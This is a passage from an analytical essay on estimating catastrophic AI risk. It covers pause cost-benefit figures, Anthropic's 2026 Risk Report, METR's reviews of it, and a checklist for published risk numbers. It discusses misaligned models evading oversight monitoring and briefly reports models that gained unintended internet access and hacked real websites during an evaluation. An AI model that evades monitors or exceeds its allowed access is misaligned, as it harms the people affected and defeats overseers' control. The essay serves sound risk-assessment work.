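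The third column is the weak point. If the audits removed 0.001% of the risk instead of 1%, they would be worth their cost only at risks above 2.9%, and so not at the superforecasters' estimate. The approach makes the exact probability less important, but it still requires an estimate of what each measure achieves, which may be just as hard to defend. A measure can also be worthwhile at every estimate and still be far too small. Audits that reduce a 10% risk to 9.9% pass the test in the table but leave nearly all of the danger. The reader who objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about restrictions argued similarly that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

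Relying on the wrong risk figure when deciding whether to pause AI development could cost a government trillions of dollars. If the true risk is 0.1% and the government pauses, it spends $3 trillion on safety worth $340 billion, a net loss of about $2.7 trillion. If the true risk is 10% and it doesn't pause, it misses a net benefit of $31 trillion. The second mistake is more than eleven times as costly, which favours pausing if the two mistakes are equally likely.

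That comparison leaves out some of the harm restrictions can do. The French company Mistral, which publishes its models for others to modify, told Axios that having a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. Someone who expects restrictions to concentrate power permanently could reasonably consider the first mistake much more harmful.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

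People who assess real AI systems have to reach conclusions without settling these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's most capable models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. For misalignment, Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm expected with safeguards in place, so the rating combines probability with severity. It divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and analyses each as a product of up to three factors, which it rates in words instead of numbers. The next table follows a LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*.

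| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from past behaviour | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular contexts | Low, combined with expected harm | (combined) | Low |

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably can't evade oversight without leaving traces. If that is true, the fact that Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. Otherwise, several of the other claims fail too.

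Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably try repeatedly to cause harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi doubts this because of an earlier failure. During an evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

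METR, an independent evaluation group, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

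One can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. A model that isn't capable of causing serious harm is unlikely to cause it, but that doesn't show that the model's tendencies are safe or that the safeguards work. METR's reason for agreement applies only until a company trains a more capable model. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

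The review partly supports several of the positions above. METR reached a useful judgement about an unprecedented event without giving a probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer. But a regulator who puts the burden of proof on developers would see that Anthropic hadn't met it, even though its conclusion was probably right. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

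METR had much more access for a separate study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The greater access didn't give the public more to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the assessment. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

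### "Low" or a number

One advantage of a verbal rating such as "low" is that nobody can divide it by one in 100 million and present the result as a precise gap. A verbal rating also suits the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations, according to METR. Assessors can agree on "low" and move on to discussing safeguards, whereas arguing over whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.3% might teach them little.

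Readers can't tell from a verbal rating which probabilities have been ruled out. A developer could honestly call a one-in-10,000 annual risk low, although it is 10,000 times Russell's limit. Readers also can't tell how much a rating has changed. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and in another report it gave a rating of "very low, but higher than" before. That increase could have been 10% or tenfold.

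Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's individual claims still added up to "very low", according to thezvi, and the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. A numerical range can distinguish higher risk from greater uncertainty. A move from 0.01–0.1% to 0.1–1% would mean the assessor thinks the risk has risen, while a move to 0.001–1% would mostly mean the assessor is less certain.

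Probabilities given in words are also hard to multiply. If "very low" in the second row of Anthropic's table means 0.01% to 1% and "somewhat low" means 10% to 40%, the chance that such misalignment occurs and gets past the safeguards is anywhere from 0.001% to 0.4%. If the resulting harm were human extinction, the expected loss would be between 80,000 and 32 million lives. Few people would describe both ends of that range with the same word. The percentages assigned to the two phrases are invented for this example, and every reader has to make similar assumptions because no numerical ranges have been published.

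The best format is probably a word with a stated range, a period and a note on the quality of the evidence. For example, an assessor could write "low, meaning 0.01% to 1% over the next year, mainly because current models lack the ability". This format is no more precise than the assessor's knowledge, but it lets a regulator compare the whole range with a limit. In this example, even the lowest figure, 0.01%, would exceed Russell's limit.

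### Ten checks for a published figure

1. Event: what exactly has to happen?
2. Period: by when, and does the limit cover the same length of time? Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and has elsewhere put the existential threat at over 50% without a deadline, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, report.
3. Conditions: what does the figure assume about future AI and safety work? In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano's estimate of roughly a coin flip for an AI takeover applies if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.
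4. Sources: where does each input come from, and can outsiders check it?
5. Units: do the two halves of the ratio match?
6. Limit: who chose the acceptable or ideal level, and on what grounds?
7. Averaging: is the figure a mean, a median or one person's answer?
8. Effort: what counts as safety work, and what counts as capability work?
9. Range: what result do other defensible inputs give?
10. Largest influence: which input moves the result most?

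The next table applies these checks to the three figures from the start of the discussion of risk and effort: Russell's gap of ten million, the ratio of 28 to 1 from Olson's count, and the shortfall of 3,000 to 15,000 based on Jones's model.

| Check | Risk gap: 10 million | Effort ratio: 28 to 1 | Effort shortfall: 3,000–15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction | None needed | Human extinction |
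| Period | None for the estimate, a year for the limit | March 2026 | Ten years of spending, compared with 2024 |
| Conditions | Companies succeed in building AGI | None | AI arrives, and money reduces the risk |
| Sources | Company chiefs' guesses and Russell's judgement | Public profiles; three companies dispute the count | Assumed parameters and a rough spending total |
| Units | Mismatched, unless all the risk falls in one year | Matched | US optimum divided by world spending; years of consumption mismatched in the model |
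| Limit | One in 100 million per year | No target | Where another dollar removes less than a dollar's worth of risk |
| Averaging | One figure chosen from a range | None | Mean of simulations at the upper end |
| Effort | Not used | All other staff count as capability | Leaves out most work inside companies |
| Range | Below 1 to 10 million | 14 to 58 | No shortfall to 25,000 |
| Largest influence | The limit | Who counts as safety staff | Risk removed per dollar |

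The defensible claim about the risk gap is that nobody has shown the annual risk of extinction from AI to be below one in 100 million. This is enough for someone who accepts Russell's limit and puts the burden of proof on developers. The factor of ten million can be defended only if all the risk falls in a single year.

Safety staff made up less than 7% of the workforce at the four companies in March 2026, even if Glass.ai found only half of them. The effort ratio doesn't show that this is too little, although people usually draw that conclusion from it.

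The shortfall can be defended only as a conditional claim. With the units corrected, someone who accepts Jones's assumptions about what money can achieve and puts the risk of extinction at 5% should conclude that safety spending is hundreds of times too low, even on the most generous count of present spending. If they put the risk at 1% instead, they should conclude that extra spending isn't worth its cost.
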